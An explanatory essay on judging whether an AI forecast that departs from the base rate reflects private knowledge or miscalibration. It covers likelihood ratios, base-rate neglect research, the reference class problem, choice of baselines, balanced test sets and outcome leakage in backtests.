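# When an AI forecast departs from the base rate: telling private knowledge from miscalibration

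## What a departure from the base rate claims

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened. Forecasters often start from one. Before guessing whether a particular drug trial will succeed, for example, it helps to know what share of similar trials succeeded. By 2024, some research groups were suggesting that language models could rival people at forecasting. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) urge caution about such conclusions in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, because testing a forecaster is harder than testing what a model knows about the past.

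Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance, but the base rate for events of that kind is 20%. The model may have picked up something about this event that the base rate leaves out, or it may just be wrong. The forecast alone doesn't show which, so anyone who has to act on it needs another way to tell.

Suppose the 8:10 commuter train ran late on 20% of weekdays over the past year. That 20% is a base rate, and last year's weekday runs of the 8:10 are its reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. Other reference classes would give other rates (rainy Mondays might give 35%), and choosing among them is a separate problem.

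A fellow passenger puts the chance of a late train at 50%. This is a probability forecast, a number between 0% and 100% assigned to an event that will either happen or not. To judge it, an evaluator compares it with a baseline, the forecast it ought to beat. Here the baseline is the base rate of 20%, though a market price could also serve. If f is the forecast and b is the baseline, the departure is d = f − b, which here is 30 percentage points.

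Perhaps the passenger has read that a freight train broke down up the line. That would be private knowledge, which means information or better reasoning that was available at the time of the forecast and that the baseline does not use. It need not be secret. The railway may have posted the breakdown on its website, but last year's punctuality figures do not include it. Better reasoning counts too, since two passengers can read the same notice and one may judge its effect on the 8:10 more accurately.

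The passenger may instead be a pessimist who says 50% on many mornings, though the train is late on only one in five of them, as usual. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. The pessimist is miscalibrated, because the stated probabilities differ systematically from the frequencies. Calibration is a property of a run of forecasts, so a single late train cannot establish or refute it. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing anything specific about today, for example by saying 20% every morning, provided this year resembles last year.

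### How much evidence a departure implies

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns a departure into a definite claim. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how probable that evidence is if the event is going to happen, divided by how probable it is if the event is not. Anyone who knows the baseline and the forecast can run the rule backwards and recover the ratio that would justify the move:

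implied likelihood ratio = [f / (1 − f)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

Moving from a base rate of 20% to a forecast of 50% raises the odds from 0.25 to 1, which implies a likelihood ratio of 4. The forecast therefore amounts to a claim to have evidence that appears four times as often before events that happen as before events that don't. Moving from 20% to 10% lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.11, a ratio of about 0.44, which implies evidence that appears 2.25 times as often before events that don't happen. These claims follow from the base rate and the forecast, even if the model never calculated a likelihood ratio.

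Percentage points are a poor guide to how bold a departure is. Moving up thirty points from 20% requires a likelihood ratio of 4, but moving up thirty points from 1% requires about 44. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, Gigerenzer describes driving to the US consulate in Frankfurt for an HIV test and wondering what a positive result would mean. About 0.02% of German men had the virus, and the test caught 99% of those who did and gave a false alarm for 0.5% of those who did not. Out of 10,000 men, two have the virus and will almost certainly test positive, and about 50 of the others will too. A man who tests positive therefore has roughly a 2 in 52 chance of being infected, or 4%. The positive result is very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 198, but the probability remains low because the base rate is so low. Someone who saw that result and forecast a 50%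 chance of infection would be claiming a ratio of about 5,000.

The distinction between base rate and evidence is less firm than the formula suggests. McCauley (1996) argues that, for a Bayesian, the two differ only in which comes first. In the train example, when a passenger moves from 20% to 35% on noticing that it is a rainy Monday, the same step can be described as switching to a narrower reference class or as updating on the weather and the day with a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. A model's private knowledge can therefore be just a better choice of which past cases to count.

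### Three cases behind the same forecasts

Suppose a model forecasts 1,000 questions of a kind with a base rate of 20%. It gives 250 of them a 50% probability and the other 750 a 10% probability. Here are three ways the outcomes could turn out.

| Case | Share of the 250 (forecast 50%) that come true | Share of the 750 (forecast 10%) that come true | Likelihood ratios the outcomes support |
|---|---|---|---|
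| Informed | 50% | 10% | 4 and 0.44 |
| Half-informed | 35% | 15% | 2.2 and 0.71 |
| Uninformed | 20% | 20% | 1 and 1 |

In every case, 200 of the 1,000 events happen. In the informed case, the group forecast at 50% contains 125 of the 200 events that happen (62.5%) and 125 of the 800 that don't (15.6%). The ratio of these two shares is four, as the departure implied. In the uninformed case, the group contains a quarter of the events that happen and a quarter of those that don't, as it would on average if the model had picked the 250 questions at random.

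A half-informed model is hard to classify because it has private knowledge and is also miscalibrated, and there is no reason to think such models are rare. Its forecasts reflect a real difference between the two groups but double its size. They depart from the base rate by 30 points up for one group and 10 points down for the other, while the outcomes support only 15 up and 5 down.

The three cases can't be told apart from the forecasts alone, because the forecasts are the same 1,000 numbers in each. A quarter of them are 50% and the rest are 10%, so they average 20%, and an evaluator who compares that average with the base rate will find no discrepancy even in the uninformed case. Distinguishing the cases requires outcomes or other evidence from outside the forecasts, such as a news report that the model cited and that somebody can look up. A persuasive written rationale is not enough by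 itself, since a model could attach one to every forecast in all three cases.

### Ignoring the base rate and clinging to it

An evaluator who has only the list of forecasts can make two errors. One is to accept the 50% because it seems to rest on the particulars of the case, and forget the 20% base rate. The other is to treat 20% as the right answer and every departure from it as a mistake. In the informed case, this means expecting 50 events among the 250 and getting 125.

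Psychologists have documented both errors in people. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes a first wave of research, led by Ward Edwards, which found that people revise their probabilities too little when evidence arrives. A second wave, led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, found that people often ignore base rates. The usual names for these errors are conservatism, which is giving too little weight to the new evidence, and base-rate neglect, which is giving too little weight to the prior (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022, *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*).

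Kahneman and Tversky devised the taxicab problem, the best-known demonstration of base-rate neglect. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) uses a version in which 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Green. Tests show that the witness gets the colour right 80% of the time under such conditions. Subjects were asked how likely it was that the cab was Green.

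The witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, the same strength of evidence needed to move a probability from 20% to 50%. Multiplying the prior odds of 15/85 by 4 gives posterior odds of 12/17, or a probability of 41%. Out of 100 cabs, 15 Green and 85 Blue, the witness would correctly call 12 Green cabs Green and mistakenly call 17 Blue cabs Green, so most of the "Green" reports would be wrong.

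The median answer among Bar-Hillel's subjects was 80%, the witness's accuracy, and only about a tenth came near the Bayesian answer of 41%. An answer of 80% would require the witness's report to have a likelihood ratio of about 23, but its actual ratio is 4. The result held when the order of the information, the colours and the percentages were changed. Practice does not reliably correct the error. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) gave people a simple updating problem on which most began by neglecting the base rate, and learning was still slow and partial after 200 rounds of feedback.

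Bar-Hillel argues that people ignore the base rate because it seems irrelevant to the case in front of them. She tested this by keeping the numbers and changing the story. In one version, a pumping station has two motors, and motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns and motor B 15%. A device that is right 80% of the time indicates that B caused a breakdown. The arithmetic is the same as in the cab problem, but the base rate now seems to describe each motor, and the median answer fell to 40%, close to the correct 41%. Across seven such rewritten problems, however, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%, which suggests that people had stopped ignoring the base rate but did not consistently combine it correctly with the evidence.

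In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) objected to the whole line of work, writing that "we have been oversold on the base rate fallacy." He concluded from the literature that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and that the degree depends on the task. He also objected to the word *fallacy*. He argued that few real tasks fit Bayes' rule unambiguously, and that researchers should not use the rule to conclude that people are wrong without checking its assumptions.

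The cab problem contains such an assumption. The figure of 41% is correct if 15% is the right prior for *this* cab. But 15% is the share of Green cabs in the whole city, and the prior should be their share of the cabs that might have hit someone on that street at that hour. If Green's drivers work mostly at night and make up half the cab traffic there, the prior odds are 1, and the correct answer is 80%. Bar-Hillel agrees that one can replace the citywide rate with the rate for the part of town where the accident happened, if one knows it, and that specific information often rightly dominates general information.

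*Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) distinguishes *base-rate neglect*, which describes what people do, from *base-rate fallacy*, which adds the judgment that they should have done otherwise. The paper points out that a base rate applies to a case when the case is drawn at random from the population behind the rate. Someone guessing the profession of a 50-year-old man at a dean's birthday party would do badly to start from the national figures for all professions, because the guests are not a random sample of the population.

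They also tested whether this matters to people. Students read personality sketches from a pool they believed was either 30% or 70% engineers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. When the experimenters only told them that the sketches were a random sample, the difference in pool moved the average judgment by 9.8 points. When the students drew the sketches from an urn themselves, it moved the average by 17.3 points. Consistent use of Bayes' rule would have moved it by about 27. So the apparent neglect of the base rate was partly reasonable doubt about whether it applied and partly real neglect.

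*Probabilistic fallacies* (1996), a commentary on Koehler's article, suggests that people who seem to neglect a base rate may often have a different reference class in mind from the experimenter's. That is a fair defence of people who do have another class in mind, but a weak one for most people who answer 80% to the cab problem. Their answer would be right if half the cabs on that street were Green, and nothing in the story suggests that. Bar-Hillel also cites a study by Lyon and Slovic that offered subjects a choice of reasoned statements about which information was relevant. Half of them chose the statement that only the witness counted, so they thought they needed no prior at all, rather than a better one. Another commentary, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), finds Koehler's critique persuasive on the whole but argues for keeping the Bayesian standard. That seems right,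 because Bayes' rule determines what follows from a given prior and given evidence, even though it cannot show that the prior is correct.

A gap between an AI model's forecast and the base rate does not by itself show whether the model or the evaluator is wrong. The model may be neglecting the base rate, or the evaluator may have picked the wrong one. In the cab problem, such a dispute can't be settled by checking the answer, because the cab is hypothetical. Forecasts of real events are easier to judge because they can be compared with outcomes. Koehler, replying to his commentators in *Issues for the next generation of base rate research* (1996), held that the interesting questions about base rates are best answered by studies that use real-world performance as the standard.

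The evaluator therefore starts by choosing a base rate and making sure the model has no access to the answers. According to Paleka and colleagues, the gold standard is to ask the model unresolved questions, wait for the events, and then score its forecasts. Once the outcomes are in, the evaluator compares the model's score with the base rate's, tests whether the departures carry information, and works out whether the errors come from missing knowledge or badly stated knowledge. It is worth asking only then how much the record proves, and how far to trust the model on questions where it has more information than the people checking it.

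## Choosing the base rate to compare with

Every event belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in those classes usually differ. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, gives the example of a woman from a population in which 3% of people have a heart attack over ten years. She may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and the rate in each of those groups is probably not 3%, yet all of these rates are true base rates for her. John Venn discussed the difficulty in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach named it the reference class problem in 1949.

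The choice of reference class determines how far a forecast departs from the base rate, and sometimes in which direction. If a model gives this woman a 5% chance of a heart attack, its forecast is above the rate for her population but may well be below the rate for diabetics who smoke.

*On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes Reichenbach's example of a man of forty with tuberculosis. To estimate the man's chance of dying, one could use the death rate among men of forty or among people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach thought the answer obvious: "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics."

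The narrowest class contains only the man himself, and it has no useful death rate. Wider classes give steadier figures, but about people who resemble him less. Reichenbach's rule does not specify how reliable the figures must be, so it does not fix the point at which to stop widening. The features used to narrow the class also have to be relevant. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, points out that splitting a class by an irrelevant attribute gains nothing.

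Sometimes a case belongs to two overlapping classes, and neither class contains the other. Franklin repeats an old puzzle about whether Jones, a Texan philosopher, is a millionaire. In the puzzle, 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. Franklin calls the problem unsolved and adds that any combination of two such conflicting figures would be unreliable even if it were correct. Reichenbach advised collecting data on the overlap. Forecasters often meet milder versions of the problem, for example when a company whose drug trials usually succeed tests a drug for a disease on which most trials fail.

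Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing a reference class remains even if probability is not defined as frequency, and Devanesan applies his argument to medicine. Some people treat a probability as a degree of belief. If beliefs only have to be consistent with each other, a person may give the sun a 99% chance of exploding tomorrow, as long as they give it a 1% chance of not exploding, so these probabilities are no guide to what to expect. If beliefs also have to fit the evidence, the evidence includes frequencies from several classes, and the person has to decide how to use them. Other people define probability as the tendency of a physical setup to produce an outcome, but they must decide which conditions belong to the setup.

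Hájek found versions of the reference class problem in every interpretation of probability with enough content to guide belief. His remedy was to treat every probability as relative to a stated condition, such as the chance of a heart attack given that she smokes. Probabilities with different conditions then don't contradict each other, but someone who has to act still needs to pick one. An evaluator who treats the model's forecast as a degree of belief still has to choose a base rate to compare it with.

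### Choosing a class by statistical criteria

The choice of class matters to lawyers because each side in a case can pick the one that suits it. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the exposure doubled her risk. She wants her background risk to look low, so she proposes women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The defendant replies that she smokes or takes hormone supplements.

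Cheng proposes treating the choice of reference class as a problem of model selection, the branch of statistics that deals with how complex a model should be. A very narrow class, like a curve that bends to pass near every data point, follows accidents in the data and predicts new cases badly, which statisticians call overfitting. A very broad class misses real patterns, like a straight line drawn through points that lie on a curve. Statisticians have formulas that favor models that fit the data but penalize complexity, and Cheng argues that a court can use them to compare the classes the two sides propose.

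A small example shows how this works. An evaluator has ten past cases that closely resemble the event in question, and it happened in four of them. There are also 1,000 looser cases, in which it happened 200 times. Should the ten have a rate of their own? One common formula is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates to estimate, L is the probability of the observed outcomes under those rates, and a lower value is better. Giving the ten close cases their own rate improves the fit, which lowers the second term by 2.07, but the extra rate adds 2 to the first. AIC is therefore 0.07 lower for the narrow class, which makes the base rate 40%. With three hits instead of four, AIC would favour the broad class. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is similar, but for each rate it adds the logarithm of the number of cases instead of 2. That logarithm is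 6.9 here, so BIC favours a single rate of about 20%.

The formulas make the choice explicit, but the evaluator still has to choose a formula, and in this example that choice doubles the base rate. Cheng accepts that nobody knows how to find the single best model, and says a court only has to decide which of two proposed classes is better.

An evaluator usually has no opposing side and must come up with the candidate classes alone, which risks overfitting. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that these criteria cannot correct for overfitting when someone builds the candidate models after seeing the data, or considers too many of them without a positive reason for each. An evaluator makes both mistakes by trying forty classes until one makes the model look good or bad.

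Franklin thinks Cheng's approach is workable but prefers a simpler one. The analyst finds out which features are associated with the outcome and uses the class of cases that share all of them, provided it is large enough. This may settle which class to use when there are millions of records, but an evaluator with only ten close cases still has to work that out.

### Blending a narrow class with a broad one

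The evaluator doesn't have to choose between 40% and 20%. Four hits in ten is weak evidence that the true rate in the close cases is above 20%, because a class with a true rate of 20% would produce four or more about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the close cases runs from about 17% to 69%. The interval for the looser cases is narrower, about 18% to 23%, but it estimates the rate for a slightly different class of events.

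A standard way to combine them is to express the broad class as a Beta distribution, a range of plausible rates described by two numbers, a and b. It works as if the evaluator had already seen a hits and b misses. Beta(4,16) has an average of 4/20, or 20%, which matches the broad class. The evaluator then adds the ten close cases:

blended rate = (a + hits) / (a + b + cases) = (4 + 4) / (20 + 10) ≈ 27%

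The answer is nearer to 20% than to 40% because the prior counts as 20 cases and the close class has only ten. That gives 20% two-thirds of the weight.

The 1,000 looser cases count as only 20 because the weight of the prior depends on how much the rates of narrow classes vary around the broad class's rate. Having many cases in the broad class only makes the estimate of that central rate more accurate. Beta(4,16) has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so it suits a field in which most narrow classes have rates between about 11% and 29%. Counting the looser cases in full would give 204 hits in 1,010 cases, or 20.2%, and the close cases would hardly affect the result. That would be correct if close and loose cases had the same underlying rate, but then there would be no reason to single out the close ones.

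The evaluator can check this by dividing the 1,000 cases into narrow groups and measuring how much more their rates differ than chance would produce. If the excess is small, a heavier prior such as Beta(20,80) is appropriate, and the blend falls to 22%. If it is large, Beta(1,4) is appropriate, and the blend is 33%.

Even with the right prior, the blended rate is uncertain. With a Beta(4,16) prior, its 95% interval runs from roughly 13% to 44%. If a model forecasts 50%, the implied likelihood ratio is 4 against a base rate of 20%, 2.75 against 27%, and 1.5 against 40%. A minor piece of news could account for a ratio of 1.5.

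Some forecasting studies already use a light version of this method. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) sometimes falls back on a historical frequency with Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a hit and half a miss to the record. This keeps a short record from producing a forecast of 0% or 100%. But it pulls the estimate slightly towards 50% rather than towards the rate in a broader class, so it doesn't correct a record of four hits in ten.

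### The baselines in use

In weather forecasting, *skill* means accuracy relative to a reference forecast. CAWCR's Australian guide *Forecast Verification* lists three common references: random chance, persistence (the assumption that the latest conditions will continue) and climatology (the long-run record). Evaluators of AI forecasters have other options, and what a departure means depends on which reference they choose.

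| Baseline | Who could have known it beforehand | What a departure shows if outcomes bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the test set | Nobody | The model can tell some of these questions from others |
| Historical frequency for the question type | Anyone with the records | The model knows something about this question, or knows that the rate has changed |
| Crowd forecast | Anyone who could see it | The model has information or reasoning that the crowd lacked or failed to combine |
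| Market price | Anyone watching the market | The model knows something that traders had not yet built into the price |

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used the base rate of the test set. They gave six models 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, an online prediction market where people bet on events, and showed them only the text of each question. The baseline forecast for every question in a period was the share of that period's questions that settled "yes". They scored forecasts by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. On the later half of the questions, the baseline scored about 0.216. Four Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.1 and 4.6) scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The older Qwen2.5 models scored 0.210 in the 32B version, too close to the baseline to distinguish, and 0.234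 in the 7B version, which was worse.

The share of "yes" outcomes among the test questions is a hard baseline to beat, because nobody knew it in advance and no other constant forecast could have scored better on those questions. It can even be unfair when there are few questions. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn that a base rate taken from a small test sample fits the chance variation in that sample, which makes real forecasts look less skilful than they are. However, the baseline ignores what each question is about, which makes it easier to beat.

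Using a historical frequency as the baseline avoids hindsight. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) uses the average disruption rate in its training data as a constant forecast for its test questions. But rates change. If an event happened 20% of the time in the past and happens in 30% of the test questions, a model that forecasts 30% every time will beat the historical rate without distinguishing between questions. Its forecasts may reflect evidence of the change, or they may always run high and happen to match this period. Adding the test-set frequency as a second baseline shows that the model doesn't distinguish between questions, because it does no better than that baseline.

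For questions about a number that changes over time, such as an economic statistic, recent values matter more than a long-run frequency. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* builds a separate baseline for each of these questions by averaging the probabilities from several standard time-series models, fitted only to data from before the forecast date. Persistence, which repeats the latest value, is simpler but can fail badly. In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the records of a simulated food delivery company. One task was to forecast a figure for May from data through April. Repeating April's figure of $1.44 million missed by $1.41 million. A reference solution that worked out the relevant pay rule from six of the company's 235 tables scored 94 out of 100. A large, correct departure from persistence may therefore show only that the forecaster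 read the records.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) lists baselines for event forecasting that include general crowds, expert "superforecasters" and, for questions that a market settles, market forecasts. These forecasts can reflect the day's news as well as past frequencies, so they are harder to improve on than a base rate. The evaluator has to record the crowd's forecast or the market price at the same moment as the model's forecast. If the price is a day older, the model's use of that day's public news will look like private knowledge.

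The choice of base rate also limits what a result can prove. A model whose forecasts always match the market price never departs from that price, though its forecasts may contain far more information than the base rate. Li and colleagues did not compare their models with Polymarket's prices, so the Claude models' advantage over a constant forecast does not show that the models had information the traders lacked.

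### When private knowledge is only a better class

A model can beat a base rate just by sorting questions into types. Hamill and Juras demonstrated this with two imaginary islands where the weather is so random that no forecast can do better than giving each island's usual range of temperatures. They simulated 40,000 days of such forecasts for each island and scored how well they predicted whether the temperature would rise above zero. Across both islands, the temperature rose above zero half the time, so the standard method used 50% as the base rate. The forecasts appeared skilful, and their apparent skill increased with the difference between the islands' climates.

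If the temperature rises above zero on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other, a forecaster who gives those two numbers has a Brier score of 0.09. A forecaster who gives the pooled rate of 50% for both islands has a score of 0.25. Knowing which island is which removes almost two-thirds of the error.

Hamill and Juras found the same thing in real rainfall forecasts for the United States, using a score for yes-or-no forecasts on which 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0. Pooling the whole country gave a score of about 0.415. Grouping locations by how often enough rain fell there to count as a "yes", then averaging the groups' scores, gave about 0.28, so the forecasts did have skill, but pooling exaggerated it.

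The Polymarket test may have a similar problem. Its questions cover nine domains, including weather, sport and politics, but it uses one constant as the baseline for all of them. If "yes" is rarer in some domains than in others, a model could improve on that constant by recognising the domain. Comparing the model with a separate base rate for each domain would show how much of its advantage comes from recognising the domain.

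In the half-informed case, 35% of the questions given 50% come true, as do 15% of those given 10%. The meaning of these results can change in the same way. Suppose the questions given 50% are all about trials of drugs that doctors already use for another disease, and that such trials have historically succeeded 35% of the time, against 15% for the rest. The model's forecasts are then 15 points above the first rate and 5 points below the second, and the outcomes support neither departure. The forecasts distinguish the two types of trial but overstate the gap between them, so using the historical rate for each type would have been more accurate.

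Recognising the types still counts as private knowledge relative to a baseline of 20%, but an evaluator could easily get that knowledge without the model. It is more useful to test whether the model has any private knowledge relative to a baseline that includes what a person could quickly look up.

An evaluator can take this too far. In the informed case, where 50% of the 250 questions come true, "questions to which the model gave 50%" is also a class, with a frequency of 50%. Measured against that class, the model's forecasts don't depart from the base rate, so the model appears to have no knowledge. To avoid this, the evaluator should define classes by features that somebody could have recorded without seeing the model's forecasts.

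### Base rates created by the test

Sometimes the evaluator sets the base rate, because test designers often want equal numbers of events that happened and events that did not. For example, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses biology questions balanced 50:50, although the source data were imbalanced. A balanced test can still measure how well a model ranks the questions, but it distorts any assessment of the probabilities themselves.

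In the informed case, the model is perfectly calibrated, but a balanced test can make its probabilities look far too low. Suppose an evaluator builds the test by keeping all 200 events that happened and drawing 200 at random from the 800 that didn't. The group forecast at 50% then includes all 125 of its events that happened but only about 31 of the 125 that didn't, so 80% of the forecast events in that group happened. The group forecast at 10% includes 75 events that happened and about 169 that didn't, so 31% happened.

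The model's Brier score on the balanced test is about 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% to every question. On the original questions, it easily beats the base rate. It falls short on the balanced test only because its prior matches the real-world base rate rather than the test's.

An evaluator who knows how the sampling worked can easily correct for it. Each "no" outcome in the balanced test represents four in the original set, so counting each one four times restores the original frequencies. Alternatively, the evaluator can multiply the model's odds by 4, the factor by which the sampling raised the odds of a "yes". That turns 50% into 80% and 10% into 31%, which match the outcome frequencies in the balanced test. A third option is to tell the model about the 50:50 split before it answers, in which case ignoring the split is a real mistake by the model.

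Selection can also happen without anyone planning it. People tend to ask whether a bank will fail when it is already in trouble, so the failure rate among all banks is a poor baseline. A better starting point is usually how often the event happened in earlier questions of the same kind from the same source.

### Settling the baseline in advance

The best way to avoid picking a convenient base rate is to choose it before seeing any outcomes, and preferably before seeing the forecasts. The evaluator should write down which features define the class, where the records come from, which years they cover, and how much weight the broad class gets in any blend. Tomitsuka and colleagues similarly use a reference forecast fixed before the outcome to set the scale for scores in their forecasting tasks. As a further check, Hamill and Juras recommend running the base rate through the scoring procedure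 as if it were a forecaster. If it appears to have skill, as the island forecasts did, the procedure is wrong.

Comparing a model with several baselines is also more informative than comparing it with one. A model that beats the overall frequency but not the frequency for each question type has mostly learned to tell the types apart. If it beats the frequency for each type but not the market, its forecasts probably use information about individual events that traders also have.

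Finally, the evaluator should report how much the verdict depends on the choice of base rate. For a single forecast of 50%, it can be enough to give the implied likelihood ratios against the lowest and highest defensible base rates, such as 4 against 20% and 1.5 against 40%. For a whole record, the evaluator should repeat the comparison with each class that seemed reasonable at the start. If the evaluator finds private knowledge using one class but not another, as in the drug-trial example, the report should give both results and name the feature that separates the classes.

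## Making sure the model does not already know the outcome

Leakage is any route by which a tested model learns the outcome, or anything else that came after the forecast date. For example, two passengers might each put a 90% chance on the 8:10 train being late. One heard at 7:30 that a freight train had broken down up the line, which is private knowledge. The other heard at 8:40 that the 8:10 had come in late, and so already knew the answer. Their forecasts get the same score, even though only the first passenger's information existed at the forecast date.

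Prior knowledge of the outcome is mainly a problem in backtests. The evaluator picks a past date, tries to limit the model to information from before it, and asks about events that have happened since. But the model's training text may describe those events, and so may the pages its search tool finds.

Even slight leakage can make a model look much more skilled than it is. Suppose a model has no private knowledge about the 1,000 questions and, without leakage, would forecast 20% for all of them, for a Brier score of 0.16. The model in the informed case scores 0.13. The uninformed model could match that score by remembering the outcomes of about 190 typical questions. It could also match it if vague memories moved every forecast a tenth of the way towards the outcome, to 28% for events that happened and 18% for the rest.

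Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use a simple formula for vague memories of this kind:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the share of the gap between forecast and outcome that the leaked information closes. The Brier score squares the gap that remains, so closing half the gap removes three-quarters of the penalty. Leakage improves the score most when the forecast would otherwise have been far from the outcome and the training text covered the event well. A correct departure from the base rate also improves the score most when the outcome is surprising, so leakage is easy to mistake for private knowledge.

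To check this, they trained two copies of a Qwen model on documents about past forecasting questions. Only the first copy's documents stated the outcomes. With one document per question, the first copy's Brier score was about 0.01 better than the second's. With 64 documents, it was 0.063 better overall, 0.010 better on the easiest fifth of the questions, and 0.128 better on the hardest fifth.

### Why the scores cannot reveal leakage

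Evaluators often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly ends. If the model scores much better on the earlier events, they suspect that it memorized the outcomes.

Zhang and Stadie ran this check on five leading models, using only questions that settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised the answers if the stated cutoffs were right. Four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061. This is probably because a model's legitimate knowledge is more out of date a year after its cutoff than a month after.

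Staleness and leakage both depend on the same date, and the paper proves that forecasts and outcomes alone are not enough to distinguish them. If a backtest gives a Brier score of 0.13, the score without leakage could be anything from 0.13 to 1, however many questions the test includes. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either.

Measuring leakage therefore requires evidence from outside the backtest, such as a comparison with forecasts that cannot have leaked. For GPT-5.5, the researchers used forecasts that two related models had made in real time. GPT-5.5's advantage over them fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), a sign of leakage. This drop may overstate the effect on a typical question, because a similar estimate on the Qwen copies was about twice the true average. A separate test of five models that had looked suspicious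 on the usual check found no significant leakage, though it could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

### Outcomes in the training data

The simplest precaution is to ask only about events after the model's cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, and do not guarantee that the model has no later information. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied any knowledge of a Biden–Xi meeting that year. When the researchers' prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model described the meeting of 15 November. This shows that a model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks the information, though it doesn't prove leakage, because newspapers had discussed a November meeting in October and the date could have been a guess.

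Later training on user feedback can also add recent information, as can the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The release date is a safer limit, as long as neither the model nor its instructions have changed since.

Telling the model to ignore what it learned later does not solve the problem. In an earlier paper, *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), Zhang and Stadie argue that this fails because language models can't reliably tell when a fact first became knowable.

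*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recall economic data without search. The model recalled quarterly unemployment and consumer price inflation closely, with typical errors of 0.07 and 0.15 percentage points for the 2010s. It recalled economic growth much less accurately, with a typical error of about one percentage point.

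Statistical agencies revise growth figures after first publishing them, so a forecaster working at the time has only the early version. When the researchers asked the model for the first published figure, its answers resembled a weighted average of about two-thirds that figure and one-third the revised one. When they told the model not to use data from after the quarter in question, its estimates still tended to be higher if the next quarter's growth beat professional forecasters' expectations, after the researchers controlled for current and past growth. They call this evidence preliminary.

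The model also made mistakes about when statistics were published. The researchers tested it on 13 statistics for each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014. They asked it to imagine that it was 5 p.m. that day and name the latest month for which the statistic was out, and they repeated each question ten times. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one statistic named a month whose figure had not yet come out. For any single statistic, this happened on fewer than 7% of days. In early January 2015, for example, the model gave December as the latest month for the unemployment figure. That figure came out on 9 January, a week later than the usual schedule would suggest.

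A different prompt made the model more likely to treat new figures as already published. It then gave fewer outdated answers about inflation but named unpublished figures more often, and its overall accuracy fell. In a backtest, a model like this could base its forecast on numbers that nobody had on the forecast date, even while trying to follow instructions.

Crane and colleagues checked for leakage by examining the model's memory errors, because good forecasts would not have proved leakage. A model that beats professional forecasters may have seen data from after the forecast date, or it may just be better at forecasting. An evaluator faces the same ambiguity when a model beats a base rate.

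### Legitimate memories that are wrong

Forecasters legitimately need to remember events from before the forecast date, but their memories can be wrong. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) examines how such errors relate to forecasts in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models tried to recall the outcomes of 1,300 Polymarket questions that had closed in 2023 and 2024, and forecast the outcomes of 1,350 that were still open.

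For each forecast, the researchers found the ten most similar past questions and graded the model's memory of them. Forecasts had larger errors when more of those memories were wrong. Compared with a memory that had the right outcome but some wrong details, each wrong memory among the ten went with an error score about 0.02 higher (a coefficient of 0.20 on the share of wrong memories), and each missing memory with a score about 0.007 higher (a coefficient of 0.07). The paper calls the wrong memories "confident" because the model named an outcome instead of answering that it didn't remember, but the probabilities it gave in those cases were less extreme than when its memory was right.

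Patchy training data on a subject could cause both false memories and bad forecasts, as the paper acknowledges, so the false memories may not be causing the bad forecasts. The paper's measure of error is also a problem. It scores settled questions against their outcomes but open questions by the squared distance between the forecast and the market price, and the paper doesn't make clear which set of questions produced the two coefficients.

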